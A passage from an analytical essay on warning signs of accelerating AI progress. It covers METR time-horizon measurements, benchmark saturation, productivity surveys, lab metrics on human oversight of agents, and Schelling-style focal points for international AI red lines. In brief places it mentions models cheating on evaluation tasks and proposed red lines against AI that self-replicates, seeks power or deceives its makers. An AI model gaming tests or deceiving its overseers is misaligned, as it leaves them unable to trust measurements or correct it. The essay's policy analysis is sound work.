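| California passes a frontier AI law and brings it into force | 12 months | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| The EU's AI Act goes from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 1,900-fold | past the 18-month limit |

For responses of up to six months, the shape of the curve hardly matters. It matters a great deal for laws.

Testing is quick by comparison, but its results often take longer to reach the public. METR says there can be a significant gap between starting a measurement and publishing it. It published a time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview a month after Anthropic announced the model, and in May it still had none for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Outside reviews take longer. On 5 November, METR published its doubts about Anthropic's models of 15 July, a delay of 16 weeks, which is about how long the time horizon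 takes to double.

A company can act quickly once it has decided to. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks. Establishing that a line has been crossed takes longer. Suppose the red line is set at tasks that take a month of work, the danger begins at tasks that take a year, and a model crosses the line just after the company has published a risk report. The next report comes six months later, and the company needs another month to put its safeguards in place. On the steady curve, the safeguards are ready six months before the danger arrives, and on the middle curve, six or seven weeks before. On the fastest curve, they are six weeks too late. The company could fix this cheaply by testing every month, even if it never learned which curve it was on.

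Legislators have no such easy fix. California's law came into force about a year after it was introduced in January 2025. At that pace, a bill introduced when models reached a work-month would be in force before they reached a work-year only if the doubling time stayed constant, and then by less than a month. To meet the same deadline on the fastest curve, a legislature as quick as California's would have to introduce its bill within six weeks of METR's November measurement, when the horizon would still be around 35 hours and all three curves would look the same.

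## What happens when the tests run out

Frequent testing gives warning only if the newest models still fail some of the tests, and in 2026 METR repeatedly lacked tests that hard. The newest models' results matter most for a warning, but these models are also the first to saturate a test, scoring so high that their scores no longer distinguish them.

### Why the upper bound runs away

To measure a time horizon, METR needs tasks on both sides of the length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Take a set whose longest tasks are ten of 16 hours each, and a model whose odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. Its estimated horizon depends on how many of the ten it passes:

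| Passes out of 10 | Odds of success | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 1.5 to 1 | 24 hours |
| 7 | 2.3 to 1 | 37 hours |
| 8 | 4 to 1 | 64 hours |
| 9 | 9 to 1 | 144 hours |
| 10 | no failures | infinite |

When a model passes five tasks, one more pass adds eight hours to its estimated horizon, but when it passes nine, one more makes the estimate infinite and one fewer cuts it by more than half. Adding ten 128-hour tasks would fix this. A model with a 144-hour horizon would pass about five of them, and its estimate would be 192 hours if it passed six and 85 hours if it passed four.

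The lower end of the estimate is much more stable, because METR has plenty of shorter tasks, and success on those rules out a short horizon. METR's results show both effects. The first three rows come from the set of tasks that METR released in January 2026:

| Model | Best estimate | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 1.9 | 1.8 |
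| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The upper end of the interval is lower for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview is the stronger model. This probably means very little, since a handful of long tasks can move the upper end a lot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's description of Mythos Preview as "at the upper end" of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At 3.6 months per doubling, the interval for Mythos Preview covers almost ten months of progress, and the one for Opus 4.6 covers 13.

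Faulty tasks cause the opposite error. If a scoring error makes one of the ten 16-hour tasks impossible, a model that could do tasks of any length would pass nine and get a horizon of 144 hours. In its January revision, METR removed or changed dozens of tasks, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. Such faults hardly matter while models fail half the tasks, but they can account for most of the remaining failures once models pass nearly all of them.

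Faster progress also shortens the useful life of a test. In the example, models go from passing 20% of the 16-hour tasks to passing 80% in four doublings. That takes 28 months if each doubling takes seven months, but just over 14 if each takes 3.6. The faster case is close to what happened with CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data. According to Anthropic, models scored roughly 20% in 2024 and saturated it 15 months later.

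### The supply of longer tasks

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described the January set as already "nearly saturated", despite its extra long tasks. On 2 April, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but longer tasks cost more. *GPQA*, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000, a price that shocked many academics in 2024, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Timing people on long tasks can easily cost more. At an illustrative $100 an hour, having four people each do thirty 8-hour tasks costs $96,000. The cost rises to $480,000 for 40-hour tasks and about $2 million for tasks that take a work-month. These figures don't include writing the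 tasks or replacing failed attempts.

METR would have to double this spending every 3.6 months to keep its longest tasks equally far ahead of the models. It would also need to design tasks well beyond current models' abilities, because if a new set took six months to write, check and time, horizons would triple before it was ready.

The shortage of people is hard to solve with money. A month-long machine-learning project requires an expert with a month to spare, and METR wants several experts for each task. Instead, it has mostly estimated how long tasks take people. It had measured human times for 6 of the 14 long tasks in the original set, but for only 5 of the 31 in the January set.

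A cheaper option is a task with no maximum score. METR now uses a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A more capable AI can keep reducing the training time even after beating every human competitor, so the test takes much longer to saturate. But a training time can't be converted into a time horizon, and one kind of engineering is a narrow basis for judging AI research.

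### Breaks that come from the test

Once a developer or evaluator replaces a saturated test, the new results may not fit on the old trend line. OpenAI released its models o3 and GPT-5 about 3.7 months apart in 2025. METR's old and new tasks give different horizons for both:

| Tasks used | o3 | GPT-5 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old for both | 94 minutes | 138 minutes | 6.7 months |
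| New for both | 121 minutes | 214 minutes | 4.5 months |
| Old for o3, new for GPT-5 | 94 minutes | 214 minutes | 3.1 months |

Two models are far too few to estimate a trend, but they show how mixing tests can make progress appear to accelerate. All three rows use the same OpenAI models, yet the last row has a shorter doubling time than either set of tasks gives by itself.

METR reduced this problem by retesting 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. But it kept the old results for models before GPT-4, while its estimates for GPT-4 fell. This made progress look slower up to GPT-4 and faster after it, so the trend was slightly less straight than before.

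*METR time horizons now 10x/year* called the faster estimates of recent progress the most relevant news from the January update for people who follow AI. The estimates were important news about how fast AI had progressed since 2023, but they were not evidence that progress had sped up in January.

Changing the software around the models can also distort a trend. When METR ran its old tasks with new testing software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of this may be noise, and the differences were very small on the new tasks. But GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software. From GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon rises 27-fold if METR tests both with the new software, but only 18-fold if it uses the old software's result for GPT-4o.

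A new test can also hide an acceleration. If the added tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests, the newest models get shorter time horizons and the trend looks flatter. Directly comparing METR's February and November results would have led to this mistake. Since difficulty does not rise evenly with human time, Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside plots of difficulty against human time, especially when longer tasks are added to a test.

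The best protection is to run the same models on the old and new tests before the old one saturates. This is hard because developers withdraw old models, and weak models fail nearly all of the new tasks. Epoch AI reported that its search for an acceleration was limited mainly by a related problem, the lack of benchmarks that could compare models across a wide enough range of releases.

### From measurement to judgment

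METR, an outside evaluator, lacks tests hard enough to measure the full abilities of Anthropic's strongest models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

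METR concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

By September, METR was relying mainly on information from Anthropic. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and a few of its own tests. It had ten business days of access. METR (2026) again relied partly on Anthropic's information to assess the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it described as a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

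This may well be better evidence than METR could have collected with a few saturated tests. But it is less independent, because Anthropic chose what to measure and could review and edit the published summaries before METR approved them.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced some much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. The longer tasks let METR measure public models again. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

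The open-ended tasks were meant to test the judgment that AI research requires. Newsroom America reports that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now graded "borderline above the bar" when they design new AI evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, so a design can apparently pass this bar without being one a researcher would want.

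These grades show improvement but not how fast it is happening. Nobody knows how many steps lie between "clearly below" and "borderline above", or whether the next step would take a month or three years. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

METR is therefore best at measuring the work that reinforcement learning improves most easily. If models reach expert judgment soon, METR may have only a few coarse grades to detect it with. If judgment improves slowly, results on long, checkable tasks will make AI look closer to automating research than it is.

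### Productivity trials

An evaluator can measure how much faster people work with AI, instead of what AI can do alone. Tom Davidson suggested this early on. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, he recommended that companies use randomised trials and staff surveys, along with tests of AI research and measurements of software progress, to detect whether AI is speeding up its own development.

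In METR's original trial, programmers did some randomly chosen tasks with AI and others without it. More recent data suggested that newer models had begun to speed programmers up, but METR found that the method had become unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

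Withholding tasks can hide most of AI's effect on speed. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI makes five of them five times as fast and the other five only 1.1 times as fast. With AI, all ten take about five and a half hours, so the real speed-up is 1.8. If the programmer withholds the first five, METR measures a speed-up of 1.1.

Running several AI agents at once causes a different problem. If a programmer supervises three agents and each needs two hours for a task that used to take one hour, timing individual tasks will make it look as if AI has halved the programmer's speed. But the programmer now finishes three tasks in two hours, where they used to finish two.

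A new design avoids both problems by comparing AI models with each other. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone tried to speed up the same model-training script. METR randomly assigned each person Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and counted only the hours the person actively worked. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

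Nobody had to work without AI, and participants couldn't withhold the tasks that suited it best. If METR repeats the comparison with each new model, it can multiply the ratios to build a trend, but errors would compound. This pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result, so it can't show how much either model helps someone decide what to research.

### Staff surveys

A survey is much cheaper than a trial, and no model can saturate it, because respondents can always give a higher number. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated that Opus 4.6 multiplied their productivity by 2 (median) or 2.5 (mean), and that Mythos Preview multiplied it by 4 (geometric mean). A geometric mean is never higher than an ordinary mean, so the ordinary mean of their estimates rose by a factor of at least 1.6 within a few months.

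There is no good reason to assume that staff always exaggerated by the same factor, so the rise may be inaccurate as well as the levels. Todd notes that the survey was informal and favoured the heaviest users of AI, and cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the true gain was about 1.6, not 4. Workers elsewhere gave lower figures in a METR survey of 349 technical workers. Their median answers were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, and METR thought even these figures might be too high.

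People also disagree about how close a given survey result is to danger. Anthropic estimated that staff productivity gains from AI would have to be about ten times what it had observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that speeding up researchers about fivefold would be enough. It interprets the AI Futures Model as implying that the speedup would have to be about eightfold.

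From a gain of 4, Anthropic's estimate is 3.3 doublings away, AI Futures' is one doubling away, and Redwood's is a third of a doubling away. Even if the survey were perfectly accurate, people would still disagree about whether the warning was urgent. Redwood thinks better measurements of the gain inside companies would be hard but possible to get.

### Anthropic's three measures

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish:

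- how much of their AI research AI performs;
- how well people oversee the actions of AI agents;
- how they divide their computing power.

Anthropic included a snapshot of its own figures and said it planned to let evaluators from several outside organisations check them, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

AI's share of research is the closest of these to a direct measure of automation, but it will eventually saturate too. If AI does 90% of the work and people are the only bottleneck, research can go up to ten times as fast as without AI. At 99%, it can go up to a hundred times as fast, even though the share has risen by only nine points. Companies could fix this by reporting the share people still do, which falls from 10% to 1%, and plotting it on a logarithmic scale.

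Measuring the share of work done by AI also requires deciding what counts as work. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that Anthropic is concerned about a shift from AI collaborating with people to AI leading, for instance by choosing the direction of research. AI could do 99% of the tasks at one company while people make every important choice, and 80% of the tasks at another, including the important choices. A percentage based on lines of code or hours would make the first company look more automated, even though AI leads only at the second.

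The figures on oversight can show whether people would notice and stop an agent doing something harmful, which affects how long a response would take. These figures could get worse because a company gave its agents more freedom, even if the agents had not become more capable.

Computing power is easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. It also has no maximum score, so it can't saturate. If a company suddenly gave far more of its chips to AI agents doing research, outsiders with access to figures on chip use could see the change before the resulting models were ready to test. But those figures would not show what the agents had discovered, and better algorithms can speed up progress without a company changing how it uses its chips.

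These measures would be most useful if evaluators could publish the details. Evaluators can use internal access in place of a saturated test, but if the company redacts the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, everyone else has to rely on the evaluators' judgment.

### A stuck alarm and a false plateau

Once a test is saturated, a developer can no longer use it to show that a model is below a red line, and can say only that it "cannot rule out" that the model has crossed the line, as Anthropic nearly did with Claude Opus 4.6. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections to earlier models when they could neither prove nor rule out that the models increased the risk from weapons.

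A saturated test fails in a reasonable way if doubt about a model's safety is enough to trigger the response. But the alarm then stays on for every later model, including far more dangerous ones, and the developer needs a harder test and a higher red line to measure how much the danger has grown. If the response requires proof of danger instead, a saturated test can keep the alarm from ever going off.

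When the tests run out, a trend loses its newest points, which hold most of the information about a recent change. In the earlier example, where the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.5, seven models put the extra slope 2.3 standard errors above zero. If the last two models have no usable scores, that figure falls to 1.4, and analysts can no longer tell the acceleration from noise.

Treating a test's upper limit as a measurement can make progress seem to level off when the models have simply become too good for the test. Suppose five models are released 3.6 months apart, with true time horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, and the test can't measure beyond 16. An analyst who records the last two as 16 hours and fits a straight line on a log scale will get a doubling time of 7.2 months instead of 3.6.

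METR avoids this mistake by reporting "at least 16 hours", and the lower bound is still useful for some red lines. The interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so METR could be fairly confident that Mythos Preview had passed an eight-hour line, but could not tell whether it had also passed Rein's 40-hour mark.

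## Why arbitrary red lines can still work politically

Evaluators who have run out of hard tests can't say exactly where danger begins, so any red line they propose is partly arbitrary. This is a scientific weakness, but an arbitrary line may still be good enough for a red line's political purpose, which is to get rivals to act at the same time.

### Focal points

The idea of a focal point comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy. A focal point is an option that people converge on because it is conspicuous, whether or not it is the best. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, he describes asking people to coordinate without talking to each other. When they had to name heads or tails and would win only if they matched, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet somebody in New York without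 agreeing on a place, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all of them chose noon.

In another puzzle, players had to try to tick the same square in a grid of sixteen. Two people choosing at random would match 6% of the time. But 24 of Schelling's 41 respondents ticked the top left square, so two people from his sample would both have picked it about a third of the time. The top left square is no better than the others, and people pick it only because they expect each other to think of it.

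A focal point also has to be unique. Schelling gave some people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to meet a partner. The eleven who chose the house would all have met, while the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one.

Focal points can work even when the players want different things. Suppose A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both say heads, the prizes are reversed if both say tails, and neither gets anything if their answers differ. B prefers that both say tails, but if B expects A to say heads, saying tails earns nothing. Schelling found that people quite often accepted the worse option for them because they knew the other side would expect it.

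People who can talk to each other also settle on simple answers. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* quotes Schelling's observation that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in something as crude as equal shares. Each side could ask for slightly more, but would then have no obvious place to stop. Schelling thought that negotiators could at least defend an arbitrary focal point by asking, "If not here, where?"

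Schelling applied the same reasoning to war. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes a passage from his *Arms and Influence* about the limits observed in the Korean War. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China or use nuclear weapons, and the other side did not attack bases in Japan. Within those limits, both sides fought as hard as they could. Both armies could easily identify the river, even if it was not necessarily the best place to stop the war from spreading.

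### The argument for AI red lines

The argument for AI red lines starts from the claim that companies need a shared trigger to coordinate. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which is why Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. If companies would slow down together but not alone, each needs to know when the others will act. OpenAI proposed "common limits" to try to solve this problem.

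The trigger also has to be simple and visible, so that each company can see when a model has crossed the line and be confident that the others see it too. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 would be a poor trigger because outsiders could not see the answers.

The last premise is that the exact position of the line matters less than whether governments share it. Suppose one government wants to act at a time horizon of 40 hours and another at 80. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach the second line only 3.6 months after the first. If the governments argue for a year, the horizon will grow tenfold, so each would probably do better by accepting the other's line immediately.

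Agreeing on a line matters more than finding the optimal one only if the line leaves enough time to respond. In Schelling's puzzle any square could win, but if a disaster becomes possible at 60 hours, a line at 80 hours is useless however many governments agree on it. The argument also assumes that the parties want to coordinate. A company that expects to win the race, or a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, has no reason to agree on a line.

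### The two-degree target

The 2°C limit on global warming is probably the best-known arbitrary line in politics. The economist William Nordhaus suggested it as a rough limit in the 1970s, and EU ministers adopted it in 1996. Climate negotiators first agreed on a value for dangerous climate change in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which attributed the 2°C limit to "the scientific view" (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2013).

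Many scientists objected to describing 2°C of warming as a safe limit. In 2014 David Victor and Charles Kennel argued in *Nature* that governments should drop the 2°C target because it was effectively out of reach and average surface temperature is a poor measure of the stress on the climate. Two years later, Reto Knutti and colleagues wrote that no scientific assessment had ever shown 2°C to be a safe level. They considered the choice of limit a value judgment, since harm increases with every fraction of a degree.

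Despite these criticisms, almost every country accepted the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C in the 2015 Paris Agreement. But in 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies. The target was much more effective at getting governments to agree on a goal than at getting them to cut emissions.

An AI company can cross a capability red line with one model, which makes it easier to identify who is responsible than it is for the 2°C warming limit. No single country crosses that limit, so each can blame the others.

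### Nuclear weapons

In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their weapons. Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), pointed out that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record passed 80 years in August 2025.

The line between nuclear and other weapons is less natural than it looks. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners saw no reason to treat the small ones differently. In a passage reproduced in *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, Schelling says it is "simply an established convention that nuclear weapons are different". Levine recounts in a blog post on the lecture that US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about this "false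 distinction" in the 1950s. But in 1964 President Johnson declared that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon.

Fear of retaliation may explain part of the restraint, but nuclear powers have also held back against enemies without nuclear weapons. Schelling (2005) lists the United States in Vietnam, Israel against Egypt in 1973, Britain in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Some of those enemies had nuclear-armed allies, but fear of retaliation hardly explains why Britain didn't use nuclear weapons against Argentina.

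The nuclear taboo is easy to apply because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and any use breaks the taboo, so nobody has to argue about amounts. Few AI capabilities are like this. The taboo also applies to using a weapon, so countries could build tens of thousands of them without breaking it, while most AI red lines apply to what a model could do.

### Syria

In August 2012, President Obama said that the United States would consider it a red line if it saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria. He said that this would change his calculus but did not promise any particular response.

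In June 2013, the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, on a small scale several times. It responded with more support for the opposition. On 21 August, an attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's count. Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress for approval, but it never held a final vote. In September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and by mid-2014 an international mission had removed the declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes.

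The threat seems to have helped remove 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons from Syria, which air strikes alone would probably not have done. Critics still treat it as the standard example of a red line that failed, and its effect does not seem to have lasted. In 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators blamed the Syrian government.

The wording caused trouble from the start because "a whole bunch" left room for small attacks and nobody knew what would happen if the line was crossed. OpenAI's Critical threshold similarly did not cover a model that *may* have crossed the line.

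### Known and unknown danger points

In an experiment published in 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested when a threshold makes people cooperate. Each member of a ten-person group could contribute to a common pool up to ten chips that cost 10 cents each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player 5 cents. In one version, everybody lost €15 if the pool held fewer than 150 chips. In another, players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Players could propose a group target and pledge an amount before contributing.

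If players split the 150 chips equally, each pays €6 to avoid losing €15. Most groups that knew the danger point contributed enough chips to avoid disaster. When the danger point was uncertain, groups typically contributed fewer than 100 chips, which made disaster inevitable.

The value of one more €1 chip explains the difference:

| | Danger point known to be 150 | Danger point between 100 and 200 |
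|---|---|---|
| Effect of the chip | The 150th chip prevents the loss | Each chip above 100 cuts the risk by one percentage point |
| Gain to the giver | €15.05 | €0.20 |
| Gain to the whole group | €150.50 | €2.00 |

When players know where the danger point is, a player whose chip will complete the target gains by contributing it. If the danger point is uncertain, a contributed chip gives the group twice what it costs, but the player who pays for it gets back only a fifth of the cost.

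Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a treaty needs no other enforcement if countries know where a catastrophic threshold is, because a country that breaks the treaty would bring the catastrophe on itself.

A little uncertainty does no harm. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a dividing line below which cooperation should succeed and above which it should fail, and found that people's behaviour changed sharply around it. With the payoffs above, if the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, the last €1 chip is worth contributing when

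*15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1*

This gives a maximum width of about 16 chips, or a range from 142 to 158.

In another version of the 2012 experiment, players knew the danger point but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. This uncertainty reduced cooperation only slightly. Disagreement about how bad an AI catastrophe would be may therefore be less of an obstacle than disagreement about when it becomes possible.

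AI is much closer to the uncertain version of the game. Anthropic and Redwood Research, for example, differ by a factor of two on how productive AI would have to make researchers to double the pace of progress. That range is far too wide for cooperation in the game. Nobody knows how likely each value in the range is, and other experiments have found that players cooperate even less when they don't know the probabilities. But early signals of willingness to contribute helped groups deal with the uncertainty, and people still contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

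An agreed red line can partly change companies' incentives. If governments penalise any company whose model crosses the line, companies face a known threshold even though the real danger point remains uncertain. But governments then have to enforce the line themselves, instead of relying on fear of the catastrophe, and they have the same problem of coordinating with each other.

### International proposals

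In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks, or deceives its makers. At a summit in Seoul that May, governments recognised their role in identifying thresholds for severe risks, according to CFG's *AI risk thresholds*. Sixteen AI developers also promised to publish safety frameworks.

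The campaign Global Call for AI Red Lines published *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) on 22 September, asking governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award.

The campaign lists examples of red lines but endorses no specific ones, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some of its examples concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what AI systems can do, such as replicating themselves without permission. Global Call for AI Red Lines reports that the same six areas of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, came up independently at each of its workshops.

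This is mildly encouraging, although people who attend workshops on red lines are not a random sample. Choosing a particular line within each area is harder. Schelling's respondents found each other because they thought of the same station, and agreeing only to meet somewhere in New York would not have been enough.

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They named no thresholds, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

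The United States and China made a separate agreement that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They had agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had extended this principle to all major military operations, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

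Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that, at the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His deadline would fall almost a year after the Global Call's. In early December, governments still had no international agreement on a capability threshold.

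The United States and China have agreed on how to use AI, but not on how capable it may become. "A person must decide" is a good focal point because it is short and has no number to argue about. It also requires little sacrifice, since both governments want to control their own weapons anyway, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would accept a line that required them to stop developing a valuable model.

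*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become possible only in a crisis. A disaster could supply a focal point, as Hiroshima did, but a warning is meant to prompt action before a disaster happens.

### Objections

A red line can encourage companies to stay just below it. For example, they can train capable models with slightly less compute than a legal threshold, or release a model that scores just under a limit and improve it later. This is a drawback, but not a reason to have no line. If models just below the line are too dangerous, regulators have drawn it too high or left too small a margin.

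Erosion by small steps is harder to prevent. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes a child told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and the parent never finds a good moment to object. If regulators let each new model exceed the last accepted level by 3%, the accepted level will double after 24 models.

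The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes* quotes Schelling's worry that there may be "no stable focal point except at the extremes". For AI, the extremes would be a complete ban on some kind of development and no limit at all. A threshold of 40 hours lies in between, and a company can always ask why 41 should be forbidden. But 40 hours is a working week, which makes it easier to remember and defend than 37.

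Lines also lose credibility when nobody responds to a crossing. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, notes that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make sincere threats but "change their minds when the chips were down". A government that has promised to shut down its leading AI company may well do the same. A smaller response, such as an emergency meeting and an outside inspection within a week, would do less to stop a dangerous model, but governments are more likely to carry it out. It could also lead to stronger measures while there is still time.

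### Whether a rate can be focal

A rate of progress is harder to see than a river or a nuclear explosion, but economic policy has made at least two rates famous, even though neither number came from a precise calculation.

New Zealand set the first formal inflation target in 1990, at 0–2%, after its finance minister had mentioned a similar range in a television interview. Other central banks gradually settled on 2%, including the US Federal Reserve in 2012 and the Bank of Japan in 2013. Economists have argued seriously for other targets. In 2010, the IMF's chief economist, Olivier Blanchard, and two colleagues asked whether 4% might be better. But when US inflation reached 9% in 2022, the Federal Reserve kept its 2% target and raised interest rates.

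People's expectations help to keep inflation near the 2% target, because a company that expects other prices to rise by 2% has a reason to raise its own by about as much. An AI speed limit would lack this advantage, since a company that expects its rivals to obey the limit has a stronger reason to break it.

The EU's limit on government deficits, 3% of national income, is a closer comparison because each government may gain by breaking it. Guy Abeille, a former French budget official, has said that he and a colleague came up with the number in 1981 because President Mitterrand wanted a simple limit. European governments put the 3% figure in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992.

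A deficit adds to debt, so the 3% rule limits a rate of change. If deficits stay constant, debt as a share of national income eventually settles at roughly

*deficit ÷ growth of national income*

If an economy grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, a steady deficit of 3% of income eventually leads to debt of about 60% of income, the treaty's other limit. People can therefore check even an arbitrary rate against a level they care about.

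Governments have often broken the EU's 3% deficit limit. In 2003, EU finance ministers suspended the excessive deficit procedure against France and Germany, and in 2016 the EU set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero. Although the 3% figure has been much less successful as a limit, it has been very successful as a focal point, since governments still argue about budgets in terms of it.

Both rates depend on statistical offices that regularly publish figures, using methods that others accept. In 2009, Greece revised its expected deficit for that year from 3.7% of national income to 12.5%, and the EU then gave its own statistical office stronger powers to check national accounts. Starting in 2007, Argentina's government interfered with the country's inflation figures, and people turned to private estimates that were often more than twice as high. The official rate was no longer useful for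 coordination, even though everybody still knew what an inflation rate was.

AI has no comparable statistical office. METR is probably the closest to one, but it depends on companies for access and has had to leave out much of its evidence. Its methods also change as it runs out of hard tasks. For recent models, its original tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days and its January set gave 89. If governments had agreed that capability must not double in less than 100 days, AI companies would have met the limit on the original tasks but broken it on the January set. Before a rate can work as a red line, the parties need a body they trust to choose the tasks and the starting date, with enough access to check the results. The institution the leaders proposed in September could be that body, but so far they have only asked UN members to explore the idea.

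## Red lines drawn on rates and on continuous measures

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a large enough jump in the pace of AI development as crossing one of their own red lines, regardless of any single test result, although no trusted public body measures that pace yet. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of red line, a fixed limit on pretraining loss, which companies already track as a trend.

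### Two thresholds on speed

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities improving at double the "fastest sustained rate" from before AI helped much with the company's research. AI's research work must also be a plausible reason for the acceleration, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

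Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model can reach Critical in self-improvement in two ways. The first is a level of capability, an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists. The second is a rate of progress, where the model causes a generational improvement, like the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the pace holds for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

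| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
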